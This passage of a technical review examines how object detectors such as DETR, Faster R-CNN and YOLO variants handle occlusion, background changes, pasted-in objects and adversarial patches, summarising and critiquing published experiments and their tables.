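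Separated COCO contains 3,522 objects whose visible outline is in several pieces, such as a car behind a row of horses. Occluded COCO contains 5,550 partly hidden objects whose visible outline is in one piece. It leaves out objects behind things that COCO does not label, such as fences, because the method needs outlines of both the hidden object and the one in front.

Zhan and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN and a multi-stage version of it, Cascade Mask R-CNN, with Swin transformer backbones of three sizes. They counted an object as found if the detector outlined it with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU above 0.75.

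| Detector | COCO box mAP | Found, Occluded COCO | Found, Separated COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 46.0 | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-S | 48.5 | 61.1% | 33.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, Swin-B | 51.9 | 62.9% | 36.3% |

Objects in several pieces are much harder, and a stronger detector helps only a little. Adding a module that also predicts the outlines of the objects in front and behind raised both rates by about 3 points for the smallest model. But many of the failures may be inaccurate outlines rather than missed objects, because the IoU here compares outlines and the 0.75 threshold is strict. Zhan and colleagues give no rate for unoccluded objects, so the table cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from occlusion.

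There seem to be no results on these sets for D-FINE, RF-DETR or other recent DETR-style detectors. Most of these detectors return boxes without outlines, so a tester would have to score the boxes instead. That would be simple, and it would give a better idea of how the detectors handle occlusion than tests with black squares can.

### Confident boxes on the wrong object

The closest recent test of a DETR-style detector is *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026), which examines whether a robot can rely on a detector's confidence to decide when it needs a better view. It uses Grounding DINO, which adds written descriptions to the DETR-style detector DINO and scored 48.1 AP on COCO in one setting (*Grounding DINO*, 2023). Each simulated scene places a target, such as a soup can, behind a wall of 3 to 12 other food items. The target counts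 as visible if at least 40 of its pixels show.

The target was visible in every scene with 3 items in front of it, but in only 12% of scenes with 12 items. Grounding DINO's average confidence was 0.40 in both cases, and it still returned a box above the threshold in 92% of the scenes with 12 items. When the target was heavily hidden, all of the confident boxes were on similar items nearby.

Grounding DINO had trouble with these small images (224 by 224 pixels) even when the target was fully visible, with only 29% of its confident boxes on the target. OWLv2's average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04 as the target disappeared, so not all detectors that search by description stay equally confident when the target is hidden.

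Real video showed a similar problem. In frames where the tracked object's visible area fell below 30% of its usual size, the test produced a detection 99% of the time, but 94% of those detections were not on the tracked object. A tester who checked only whether the right class was detected anywhere in the frame would have counted the object as found in nearly all of these frames. Some of the objects may have been far away or partly outside the frame rather than hidden behind something.

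## How much do detectors depend on the background?

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) showed that image classifiers can often name the object in a photograph from the background alone, and that an unsuitable background can make them misname an object in plain view. A detector might depend less on the background, because it has to draw a box that fits the object as well as name it.

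### Why surroundings can help or mislead

Surroundings help most when an object is hard to recognize on its own. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020) reproduces two blurred pictures of the same blob, which looks like a car in one and, turned on end, like a pedestrian in the other. Small objects can also be hard to recognize on their own, and most objects in COCO cover less than 1% of the image.

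Borji also trained classifiers on parts of COCO photographs to measure how well an object's surroundings identify it. Accuracy was 86.7% using only the contents of the object's box and 69.7% using only the surroundings, out to twice the size of the box. Using both raised accuracy to 87.7% at best, one point above the object alone. The surroundings contain a lot of information, but most of it is redundant when the object is clearly visible.

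Background information misleads a detector when an object appears in an unusual place. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) demonstrated this in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* with images made of four small clothing pictures in a square. The network has to decide whether the top-left picture shows a pullover or a shirt, and the other three serve as context.

The detectors compared differ in how much context their designs can use. R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, cuts each candidate region out of the photograph before processing it, so it cannot use the surroundings. Faster R-CNN processes the whole photograph first and cuts the regions out of the resulting feature map, where each cell already contains some information about its neighbours. YOLO does not cut out regions and can use the whole image. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a small network of each type.

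| The other three pictures | R-CNN type | Faster R-CNN type | YOLO type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Match the class 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Always match the class | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Always match in training, swapped in the test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the two networks that could use the context scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. They had learned to rely on the other three pictures and ignore the garment in question. This is an extreme case, since real surroundings are never so reliable in training. Kayhan and van Gemert did not test DETR, but it belongs with YOLO here because its encoder connects every part of the image with every other.

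### White, noisy and black backgrounds

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested detectors on COCO photographs, blacking out everything outside an object's bounding box and then restoring the surroundings in steps. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were both most accurate with a margin of 100 pixels on each side of the object, reaching 90.2% and 87%. For about three quarters of the classes, accuracy was higher with some of the surroundings than with the whole image.

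Removing all surroundings affected some classes much more than others. Faster R-CNN lost 61% on bottles. YOLOv3 lost more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books, but did better on cats, beds and giraffes. Objects in the classes with heavy losses tend to be small in photographs and the others large, although the study did not separate the effect of size.

In the reverse test, the objects were blacked out and the surroundings left intact. YOLOv3 was 4.7% more accurate on these images than on those with the surroundings hidden. However, the black rectangle still showed where the object was and roughly what shape it had, so the background was not the only clue. The test also counted a YOLOv3 box as correct if it had the right class and its centre fell in the correct grid cell, so it measured recognition more than detection. YOLOv3 recognised televisions 3.5% more often when they were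 hidden, perhaps because a black rectangle in a living room looks like a switched-off television.

Borji tested four convolutional detectors on two altered versions of COCO's validation images. The first kept all the labelled objects in each image and removed everything else. The second placed each object alone on a white background in its own image. The table shows AP for small and large objects. FCOS and SSD512 are one-stage detectors, like RetinaNet.

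| Detector | Small: original | Small: objects only | Small: alone on white | Large: original | Large: objects only | Large: alone on white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 49.9 |
| RetinaNet | 23.5 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 53.2 |
| FCOS | 26.5 | 22.1 | 8.5 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 55.2 |
| SSD512 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 44.7 | 48.4 | 45.1 |

Removing the background raised AP on large objects and lowered it on small ones. Random-noise backgrounds had much the same effect as white ones. Large objects are easy to recognise on their own, and an empty background has less clutter that a detector could mistake for an object. For small objects, the other objects in the image seem to matter more than the background. FCOS lost 4.4 points when the background was removed and another 13.6 when the other objects were removed too.

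That second drop may be partly an artefact. Single-object images outnumber the originals by about seven to one, and the detector can make false detections in each one. On white backgrounds the detectors returned between 6 and 61 boxes per object, though most probably had very low scores. Some of the loss on small objects may therefore come from false boxes rather than missed objects.

Borji also pasted nine objects, including a bear, a surfboard and an oven, onto 100 photographs from a fashion dataset. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the mean AP over the four detectors ranged from 87.0 for the bear to 6.3 for the surfboard. Borji saw no dramatic failure overall. However, Borji gives no scores for the same cutouts in their usual surroundings, so the surfboard cutout may be hard to recognise against any background.

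### Plain colours, gradients and noise

Zlotnikov and colleagues ran a similar test on their five detectors. They replaced everything except the labelled objects with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or low-frequency noise, which looks like large soft blotches. The table gives the mean, with the range in brackets.

| Measure | Plain colour | Gradient | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| rAUC | 0.95 (0.87 to 1.05) | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.95) | 0.82 (0.68 to 0.96) |
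| Missed detections | +13.3% (−2.7% to +42.6%) | +19.6% (+6.2% to +51.3%) | +32.4% (+10.8% to +67.1%) |
| False detections | −41.4% (−53.1% to −35.0%) | −36.8% (−51.5% to −25.6%) | −52.2% (−62.5% to −43.9%) |
| Accepted boxes | −15.8% (−32.4% to −9.2%) | −17.2% (−33.4% to −9.7%) | −27.6% (−41.5% to −17.0%) |

The calculation used for rotated objects can also show how many objects each detector lost when the background changed. Its two unknowns are the number of objects the detector missed and the number of false detections it made in the original photographs. All three backgrounds use the same 4,952 photographs, so each detector has three equations for these two unknowns. For all five detectors, the solution to two of the equations also satisfies the third, to within rounding. The table shows the results per 100 objects.

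| Detector | Missed in the originals | Extra misses, plain colour | Extra misses, gradient | Extra misses, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27 | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| D-FINE | 33 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| YOLO26M | 36 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 40 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Deformable DETR | 55 | 4 | 3 | 13 |

Four of the five detectors lost at most 4 objects in 100 when the background was plain. They depended little on the background, at least while the other labelled objects remained to provide context.

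A confidence threshold of 0.25 is much stricter for some detectors than for others. In the original photographs, Faster R-CNN made 0.60 false detections per object and Deformable DETR only 0.05, but Deformable DETR missed twice as many objects. On noise, Faster R-CNN's misses rose by 67% and Deformable DETR's by 24%, a gap that is large partly because Deformable DETR started with more misses. The actual losses were 18 and 13 objects in 100.

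With a noise background, the candidate existence rate (the share of objects with a well-placed box) fell by 8.4% overall, compared with 2.8% for a plain colour. Small objects were again affected most, with falls of 22.0% for noise and 9.1% for a plain colour. Both backgrounds lack context about the objects, so missing context cannot explain why noise is worse. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that its broad patterns interfere with detection.

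### Measuring how well a background suits an object

A natural background can also suit an object well or badly. To put a number on this, Zlotnikov and colleagues ran YOLO-World, which detects objects from written class names, on about 1.8 million photographs from Places365. Each photograph has a label for one of 365 kinds of scene. They counted how often each COCO class appeared in each kind of scene, then calculated a compatibility score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

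NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) · P(p))] / [−log₂ P(o, p)].

P(o) is the share of photographs that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene p, and P(o, p) is the share that contain both. If the object and the scene are independent, P(o, p) equals P(o) · P(p) and the score is 0. The score is 1 if they only occur together and approaches −1 if they never occur together.

Suppose, with invented counts, that there are 365,000 photographs, 1,000 for each kind of scene. Pizza appears in 1,400 of them, including 800 of the 1,000 pizzerias. By chance, one would expect only 1,400 × 1,000 / 365,000 = 3.8 pizzerias with pizza, so the combination is 209 times as common as chance predicts. The score is

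log₂ 209 / −log₂(800 / 365,000) = 7.70 / 8.83 = 0.87,

which is also the published value for pizza and pizzerias. Pizza scores about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

The score measures how often an object and a background occur together, not how realistic the picture looks, so a boat on a harbour background scores well even if it hangs in the sky. The counts also come from a detector, YOLO-World, which may itself report pizza more readily in a pizzeria. Scores calculated from the five tested detectors' output correlate with the YOLO-World scores at 0.68 to 0.78, but those detectors could share the same bias.

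### Objects on natural backgrounds

In the main test, Zlotnikov and colleagues placed 1,079 objects from 30 classes, such as vehicles, animals and furniture, on 30 backgrounds each.

| Detector | rAUC | Missed detections | False detections | Accepted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% |
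| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% |
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% |

These percentages are large partly because the detectors missed few of these objects in the original photographs. By the same calculation, Faster R-CNN missed at most 13 in 100 of them. If no detector made more than one false detection per original photograph, the detectors missed an additional 18 to 35 of every 100 objects, still a far larger increase than on plain backgrounds. An unsuitable or badly matched scene seems to do more harm than a plain background, although the two tests use different photographs.

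A second version of the test kept the other labelled objects and scored one randomly chosen object per photograph. Missed detections rose by between 23.5% and 71.8%, and the rAUC was between 0.75 and 0.92. The rise was smaller partly because detectors already miss more objects in ordinary COCO photographs, and the other objects may also have provided useful context.

For this second version, Zlotnikov and colleagues divided the object-background pairs into five equal groups by compatibility and measured the candidate boxes in each group.

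| Compatibility score | Change in candidate existence rate | Change in conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

These figures cover only the object in question, unlike those for rotation, so they are better evidence that boxes go missing. The confidence of the remaining boxes (the conditional score) hardly changed.

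Losses are lowest and AP is highest at intermediate compatibility, and both worsen toward either extreme, so a plot of the errors is U-shaped. The errors at low compatibility are expected, since a strange background offers no useful clues. Those at high compatibility are more surprising, because a horse in a stable should be easy to find. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn the usual size, position and lighting of a horse in a stable, and a pasted horse fits the scene but not these details. Near a compatibility score of 0, the background gives the detector no strong expectations either way.

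This explanation is plausible but untested, and there is some evidence against it. When Zlotnikov and colleagues ordered the backgrounds by how often object and scene occur together, without correcting for how common each one is, AP rose and then stayed level instead of declining at the top of the ranking. They see this as a weakness of the simpler measure, which cannot separate the most compatible backgrounds from one another. But the decline could also come from something specific to NPMI. A direct test would be to paste the horse into the stable at the right size, in the right place and in matching light, and check whether the loss goes away.

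The average losses also depend on how the tester chooses and weights the backgrounds. For natural backgrounds, the averages weight each result by the range of scores it covers. In the table above, the top fifth of the pairs covers 61% of the total range (0.70 of 1.14). If the scores in the main test have a similar spread, its averages mostly describe highly compatible backgrounds. Faster R-CNN's misses rose by 126% in a control experiment that chose backgrounds by the similarity of letter sequences in written descriptions, which has nothing to do with the images. With the simple frequency measure, they rose by only 19%.

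In a separate training experiment, a YOLO26M retrained on ordinary COCO images had an rAUC of 0.35 on swapped backgrounds, compared with 0.93 for the released model. This gap is hard to explain, and the two models had similar results for rotation and shrinking. The two experiments may have measured AP differently. In the retraining results, AP and misses per image always add up to exactly 1, as they would if AP were the share of objects found.

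### Does the same curve appear in ordinary photographs?

Pasted objects can have visible edges and the wrong lighting. The curve kept its general shape under five blending methods, but testing on unedited photographs is a stronger check. Zlotnikov and colleagues used a classifier to label the scene in each COCO validation image, gave all 36,335 objects a compatibility score, and sorted them into five equal groups.

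The detectors again did best in the middle group, whose scores lie just below 0. In the least compatible group, AP was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle group and missed detections were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible group, AP was 6% to 14% lower than in the middle group and missed detections were 8% to 23% higher.

This check removes the problem of pasting but introduces another, because the five groups contain different objects. Class is the most obvious difference. A very common object cannot reach a high score in any scene. Suppose people appear in half of all photographs and in every photograph of a playground, one of 365 equally common scenes. Playgrounds then contain people only twice as often as chance predicts, and the score is

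log₂ 2 / log₂ 365 = 1 / 8.51 = 0.12.

A pizza can reach 0.87, so the upper end of the scale contains mostly rarer objects with specialised scenes. Detectors may find these objects harder for reasons unrelated to context. The class mix could also affect the right side of the curve for pasted objects. Comparing each pasted object with its original corrects for how hard the original was to detect, but some classes may be more sensitive to any change of background.

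Size could have a similar effect, because an object in an unlikely scene is often incidental, like a car visible through a kitchen window, and therefore small. Crowding could lower the scores in the most compatible group. Books are highly compatible with libraries, for example, and one photograph of library shelves adds dozens of small, touching objects to that group. Wrong scene labels may add to the problem, because dark or blurred photographs are more likely to be mislabelled and are also harder for a detector.

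Zlotnikov and colleagues do not report results adjusted for class, size or crowding. A simple control would compare objects of the same class and similar size in photographs with similar numbers of objects. Until someone does this, the evidence is stronger for the loss at low compatibility, which is large both in ordinary photographs and for objects on new backgrounds. The loss at high compatibility is smaller and has several other possible explanations.

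### Backgrounds painted by an image generator

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) created new backgrounds with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. One network outlines the object, another writes a caption for the photograph, and the diffusion model paints a new scene around the object, guided by a written prompt. The prompt can repeat the caption, which gives a scene similar to the original, or specify a vivid colour or a texture. For a fourth, "adversarial" type of background, the software adjusts the generated image to disrupt an image classifier as much as possible.

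The test of DETR used 1,127 COCO validation photographs, chosen by hand for a clear separation between objects and background. Seven classifiers had to name the largest object in the same photographs. The table shows the scores, with the loss relative to the original photographs in brackets.

| Background | DETR, AP | DETR, recall | Classifiers, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.81 | 87.2% |
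| From the caption | 0.53 (−18%) | 0.76 (−6%) | 85.7% (−2%) |
| Colour | 0.52 (−20%) | 0.73 (−10%) | 66.7% (−24%) |
| Texture | 0.52 (−20%) | 0.71 (−12%) | 64.0% (−27%) |
| Adversarial | 0.42 (−35%) | 0.62 (−23%) | 58.7% (−33%) |

Malik and colleagues conclude that detectors cope better with new backgrounds than classifiers do, and suggest that this is because detectors train on objects within whole scenes. On these photographs, DETR coped better than the classifiers only with changes of colour and texture. It lost much more than they did with backgrounds from captions, and slightly more with adversarial ones. Mask R-CNN lost 17% with colours, 21% with textures and 36% with adversarial backgrounds, which is similar to DETR's losses. The comparison with classifiers is rough, since AP also depends on the fit of the boxes and on false detections.

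False detections might explain why DETR's AP fell by 18% with caption backgrounds while its recall fell by only 6%. If the caption mentions a dog, the diffusion model may paint a second dog in the background. DETR would be correct to detect it, but the detection would count as an error because the second dog has no label. Malik and colleagues argue that unwanted objects are not an important cause of errors in their images, based mainly on tests with colour backgrounds. However, they also ran a test on ImageNet photographs in which they hid the object and used classifiers to predict its class from the background. The classifiers were right 24.6% of the time with caption backgrounds, 20.1% with the original backgrounds and 6.3% with colour backgrounds, so the caption backgrounds contain more traces of the object's class than real ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by using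 only backgrounds without detectable objects.

The 90% to 227% rise in missed detections in ContextShift is much larger than DETR's losses, mostly because the two are measured differently. In AP, Deformable DETR lost 19% on ContextShift's natural backgrounds, almost the same as DETR's 18% to 20% on the non-adversarial backgrounds here. The percentage rise in misses is larger because the detectors missed few of these objects to begin with. AP also includes correct boxes with scores below 0.25, which count as misses at ContextShift's threshold.

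The recall results support the same conclusion. DETR's recall fell by 6% to 12%. COCO's standard recall measure has no confidence threshold, so this drop is best compared with the candidate existence rate in ContextShift, which fell by 4% to 22%.

Some real difference may remain. Malik and colleagues favoured photographs in which the object is large, partly because the diffusion model tended to extend the shapes of small objects. Detecting small objects depends most on context, so this selection probably makes DETR look more robust than it would be on ordinary photographs. A generated scene may also match the object's light and perspective better than a photograph of another place.

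### Street objects on random backgrounds

Detectors built for a single setting could depend on that setting more than detectors trained on COCO's varied photographs do. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, tested this with Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They cut out the cars, people, bicycles and other objects and pasted them onto backgrounds chosen at random from a collection of 20,000.

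When the backgrounds were changed, a convolutional detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on Cityscapes, fell from 65.4 to 43.1 mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, a loss of 34%. It scored 44.7 on unaltered street photographs from another dataset, KITTI, so new backgrounds lowered its score about as much as a change of dataset. A detector with a smaller backbone, EfficientNet-B0, fell from 39.9 to 9.2. ALDI++, which uses extra training to adapt to foggy streets, fell from 70.1 to 50.7. None of the models tested was a DETR-style detector.

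These losses are much larger than the average AP loss of 5% that Zlotnikov and colleagues found with plain backgrounds. One likely reason is that street photographs resemble one another. If nearly every car in training stands on a road, a detector may not learn to recognize a car without one. Random photographs also add new shapes and textures, as ContextShift's natural backgrounds do.

Son and colleagues trace part of the problem to pooling, a step that shrinks the feature map by combining neighbouring values. At the edge of a car, pooling mixes the car with the road behind it. Their alternative, mask pooling, combines object values and background values separately. With mask pooling, the ResNet-50 detector scored 73.6 on the original images and 59.8 on random backgrounds, a loss of 19%.

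Mask pooling needs the outlines of all the objects during testing as well as training. These outlines show where the objects are, which is much of what a detector is supposed to find. The method is also sensitive to errors in the outlines. On the original images, outlines about 10% too large lowered the score from 73.6 to 65.6, and outlines about 20% too small lowered it to 49.0. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about the cause of the detector's errors than as a practical remedy.

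The choice of background also affects how reliable the test is. Over five repetitions, the ResNet-50 detector's score had a standard deviation of about 1 point when every image had its own random background, and about 13 points when all the images in a repetition shared a single background.

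## Can adding one object change how others are detected?

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted one extra object into a photograph and left the rest of the picture alone, but some detections elsewhere in the photograph still changed. Their edit was much smaller than the one in a background test, which replaces everything around an object.

### Sliding an elephant across a living room

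Rosenfeld and colleagues call their method object transplanting. They cut an object out of one COCO validation photograph along its labelled outline, pasted it into another, and moved it in steps of 10 pixels through the positions where it fitted inside the frame. This produced about a thousand altered versions of a typical photograph. They then compared each detector's output on the altered versions with its output on the original. They tested five convolutional detectors, all versions of Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN or SSD, with mAPs between 21 and 43 on COCO.

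The title refers to an elephant pasted into a living room and shown to the most accurate of the five, a Faster R-CNN. The detector missed the elephant in several positions and reported a chair instead in one. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not touch. As its position changed, the detector missed a cup and a book and labeled a chair as a couch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases for many of the paper's other pictures. They ranked the altered images by how many new classes the detector reported and showed those near the top. They measured how often the pasted object changed the detection of other objects, but they give no figures for how often the detectors missed or misnamed the pasted object itself.

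### How often do the other detections change?

For this measurement, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 photographs and steps of 5 pixels. They paired the boxes found before and after the change, allowing only pairs of the same class, and chose the pairing with the greatest total overlap. The matching score is

S = (total overlap of the paired boxes) / max(n′ − 1, n),

where n is the number of boxes in the original photograph and n′ the number in the altered one. The −1 allows for the pasted object's own box. Suppose a detector finds four objects in the living room. After the change it finds the elephant and three of the four, with overlaps of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The score is then 2.80 / max(3, 4) = 0.70.

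The table shows the percentage of placements that counted as affected at five thresholds. A higher threshold is stricter.

| Placements | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, ignoring changes of class | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| No original box more than 20% covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No original box covered at all | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

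At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object changed the original detections in 20.6% of placements, but in only 4.5% when it covered none of them. The 20.6% includes ordinary occlusion errors and also correct responses, since the detector should stop reporting the cup if the elephant stands in front of it. The 4.5% isolates the more surprising effect, influence at a distance, but leaves out slight contact between objects. Such contact is common in real scenes, and including it raises the figure to 6.7%.

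The paper describes the threshold in two ways. In the text, a placement is affected if its score S falls below the threshold. In the table's caption, the threshold is the smallest overlap at which two boxes count as a match, and one changed detection is enough to make a placement affected. The numbers fit the first description better. The share of affected placements doubles between 0.3 and 0.5. Few boxes would move so far that their overlap fell into that range, but a photograph with two detections scores just under 0.5 when one of them disappears.

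If so, the 4.5% leaves out many cases in which one object vanishes from a busy scene, like the example above, which scored 0.70. In a photograph with fewer than 20 detections, losing any one of them pushes the score below 0.95, so the column for 0.95 shows that an untouched object disappeared in at most about 9% of the placements without contact. The score also does not drop if the detector misses the elephant but reports a kite on the other side of the room, because the −1 cancels the kite.

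These percentages come from only 29 photographs, so a few sensitive ones could account for much of the 4.5%. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between photographs or which detector produced the statistics.

### A larger test without overlap

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, ran a much larger insertion test and never let inserted objects overlap with existing ones. They used 500 COCO photographs and eight detectors: commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, two versions of SSD and two of Faster R-CNN. Each inserted object belonged to a class the detector had already found in the photograph and matched the average size of that class there. An image counted as a failure if the detections, apart from the inserted object, no longer matched the original ones perfectly, as measured by mAP.

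Wang and Su report failures in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%. This rate is somewhat inflated. Whenever an insertion caused a failure, their software moved the object towards the middle of the scene to look for more failures, and both figures count a moved version only if it also failed. Without these 9,386 images, the rate is 28,959 failures in 282,820 insertions, or 10.2%.

In a pilot study on 50 photographs, Wang and Su found that adding a bird changed other detections in 9.8% of images when they placed it at random and in 17.0% when they placed it close to an existing object. Distance therefore matters. The 9.8% is close to the upper limit of 9% from the elephant experiment, although the two studies used different detectors and criteria.

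Wang and Su checked about 800 failures by hand and found that in each one the detector had either stopped detecting an object or reported one that wasn't there. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they saw no objects change class. One possible reason is that they inserted only objects of classes already in the picture.

Neither study gives confidence statistics for the objects that disappeared, so some of the failures may be small score changes in detections that were already close to the threshold.

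### The cat that became a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues removed parts of an image to find out why YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. They first blacked out everything outside the predicted box, and the label was still "zebra". Then they also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat, and the label changed to "cat". Finally, they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

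The second step shows that pixels inside the box but not on the cat caused the zebra error. The last step shows that pixels outside the box can also change the class. This evidence is weaker because only artificial noise outside the box had an effect, while the real surroundings made no difference in the first step. It also comes from a single picture.

### What could cause effects at a distance?

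Rosenfeld and colleagues favour feature interference as the explanation, meaning that the numbers describing one object also contain information about its neighbours. This can happen when Faster R-CNN summarises a candidate region. It divides a rectangle, which includes some background, into parts and keeps the largest value of each feature in each part. In an invented example, if a "stripes" feature is 0.2 on the cat and 0.9 on something behind it in the same part, the summary keeps 0.9. Interference can also happen earlier, in the convolutional layers, which mix neighbouring positions before any box exists. YOLOv3 classifies a box from a single cell of its feature map, so in the zebra example the mixing must have happened in these layers.

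Non-maximum suppression can also pass a change along a chain of boxes. Suppose box A scores 0.9, B 0.8 and C 0.7, and B overlaps heavily with both A and C, while A and C hardly overlap. Suppression keeps A, deletes B and keeps C. If an elephant hides the object in A, that box disappears, so suppression keeps B and deletes C, although nothing covered C. But this chain starts with an occlusion, so it cannot by itself explain the 4.5% of placements in which the pasted object covered no detection. In those cases, something else would first have to change a score or create a new box.

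A detector may also have learned which objects usually occur together, and elephants and books rarely appear in the same photograph. But unusual combinations cannot be the whole explanation. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to another place in the same photograph, and detections still changed. In one case, the detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television. Wang and Su measured their 10.2% rate by adding objects of classes that were already present. Their pilot found a higher rate, 17.0%, when birds were placed near other objects, whatever the scene. That would fit some extra effect of unusual combinations, but the pilot used different photographs.

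Pasting leaves sharp edges that are rare in the training photographs. These edges may help explain why a detector misses the elephant or calls it a chair. They explain the lost cup less well, because they surround the elephant and would still have to affect the cup's detection through one of the other routes.

### Which causes apply to DETR?

No one seems to have published a repeat of the transplanting experiment on DETR or its successors. The detectors Wang and Su tested also predate DETR. *MultiTest* (2024) inserts objects and requires the other correct detections to stay the same, but it tests systems that combine a camera with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. *Stranger Things* (2026) addresses learned combinations more broadly and notes that there is good evidence for older architectures but less for modern ones.

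DETR doesn't use non-maximum suppression, which rules out one proposed cause, a chain of deleted boxes. But its queries exchange information in the decoder, even when their boxes don't overlap. A query that finds the elephant could in principle lower the score of a query that had found the cup.

DETR does not pool features from rectangular regions, but features can still mix in its convolutional backbone and encoder. Because the encoder connects all parts of the image, learned combinations of objects could affect detection at any distance. Like any other detector trained on ordinary photographs, DETR has not been trained on the edges that pasting creates.

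Experiments with optimised patches show how strong this long-distance route can be. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, placed a square of 64 by 64 pixels near the top-left corner of 100 COCO photographs, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image. They adjusted its pixels until as many cells as possible attended to the cell under the patch. With 625 cells and equal attention, each cell has a weight of 1/625, or 0.16%. If the patch raises the exponent for its own cell by 10, that cell's weight becomes

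e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 624) = 0.97,

which leaves 3% for the rest of the photograph.

The mAP of DETR-R101 fell from 54.4 to 2.1. With the smaller ResNet-50 backbone, DETR's mAP fell from 53.0 to 21.0. These patches combined the attention objective with an ordinary objective that pushed predictions towards "no object". For DETR-R101, the attention objective alone was just as damaging. Lovisotto and colleagues left out boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so nearly all of the drop in mAP came from objects elsewhere in the image.

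This experiment has no convolutional detector for comparison, but an earlier one does. In *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained two versions of Faster R-CNN on COCO, identical except that one had a non-local block, a layer that works much like DETR's self-attention. They tested each version on 4,073 images from in-car videos, using patches optimised against that version. A patch placed some distance below a stop sign made the version with the block miss a sign in 52.7% of images, compared with 7.6% for the version without it. A second type of patch made the version with the block detect false boats that did not touch the patch in 53.5% of images, compared with none for the version without it.

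Together these results are good evidence that global attention can spread a disturbance much further across an image than convolution alone, but they do not show that adding an ordinary object, such as an elephant, would cause one. Both teams searched for patterns that exploit the detector, while training gives a detector many chances to learn that one object need not affect another. DETR's success with 24 giraffes in one composite image also suggests that added objects do not always interfere, at least when they are all alike.

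An added object may have less scope to affect how others are detected in newer detectors. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that several earlier patch attacks work on global attention but not on the deformable attention of modern detectors, which samples a few points. However, *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) presents patches that redirect Deformable DETR's sampling points, some of which reduced AP to 0.

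### Hints from ContextShift

ContextShift inserts no new objects, and Zlotnikov and colleagues leave interactions between objects to future work. However, their whole-image scores suggest that changing one object may affect how others are detected. When they enlarged one object, Faster R-CNN missed that object 7.1% less often, but its misses over the whole image rose by 2.7%. The additional misses must be of other objects, although the enlarged object never overlapped with their labels. Deformable DETR missed the enlarged object 5.4% less often, and its misses over the whole image rose by only 0.1%.

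Moving an object gave a similar result for YOLO26M. Misses on the moved objects hardly changed (−0.2%), but misses over the whole image rose by 2.5%. If YOLO26M ran in its default mode, without non-maximum suppression, a chain of deleted boxes cannot explain the rise. The repaired background where the object used to be could explain it, and differences this small may partly be chance.

DETR would be convenient for a proper test because a tester can switch off its connections one at a time. After finding placements where an elephant makes DETR miss a distant cup, the tester could stop the other cells from attending to the elephant's cells in the encoder. If DETR then detected the cup, the encoder's attention would be responsible. Blocking attention between the elephant's query and the other queries would test the decoder in the same way. Pasting in a plain grey shape of the same size instead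 would show whether the effect depends on the object being an elephant.

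## Are transformer detectors more robust than convolutional ones?

Neither family is consistently more robust. Detectors with a transformer backbone tend to cope better with noise, blur and unfamiliar image styles. Adding a DETR-style decoder to a convolutional backbone does not give the same advantage, and neither design reliably protects against rotation or background changes.

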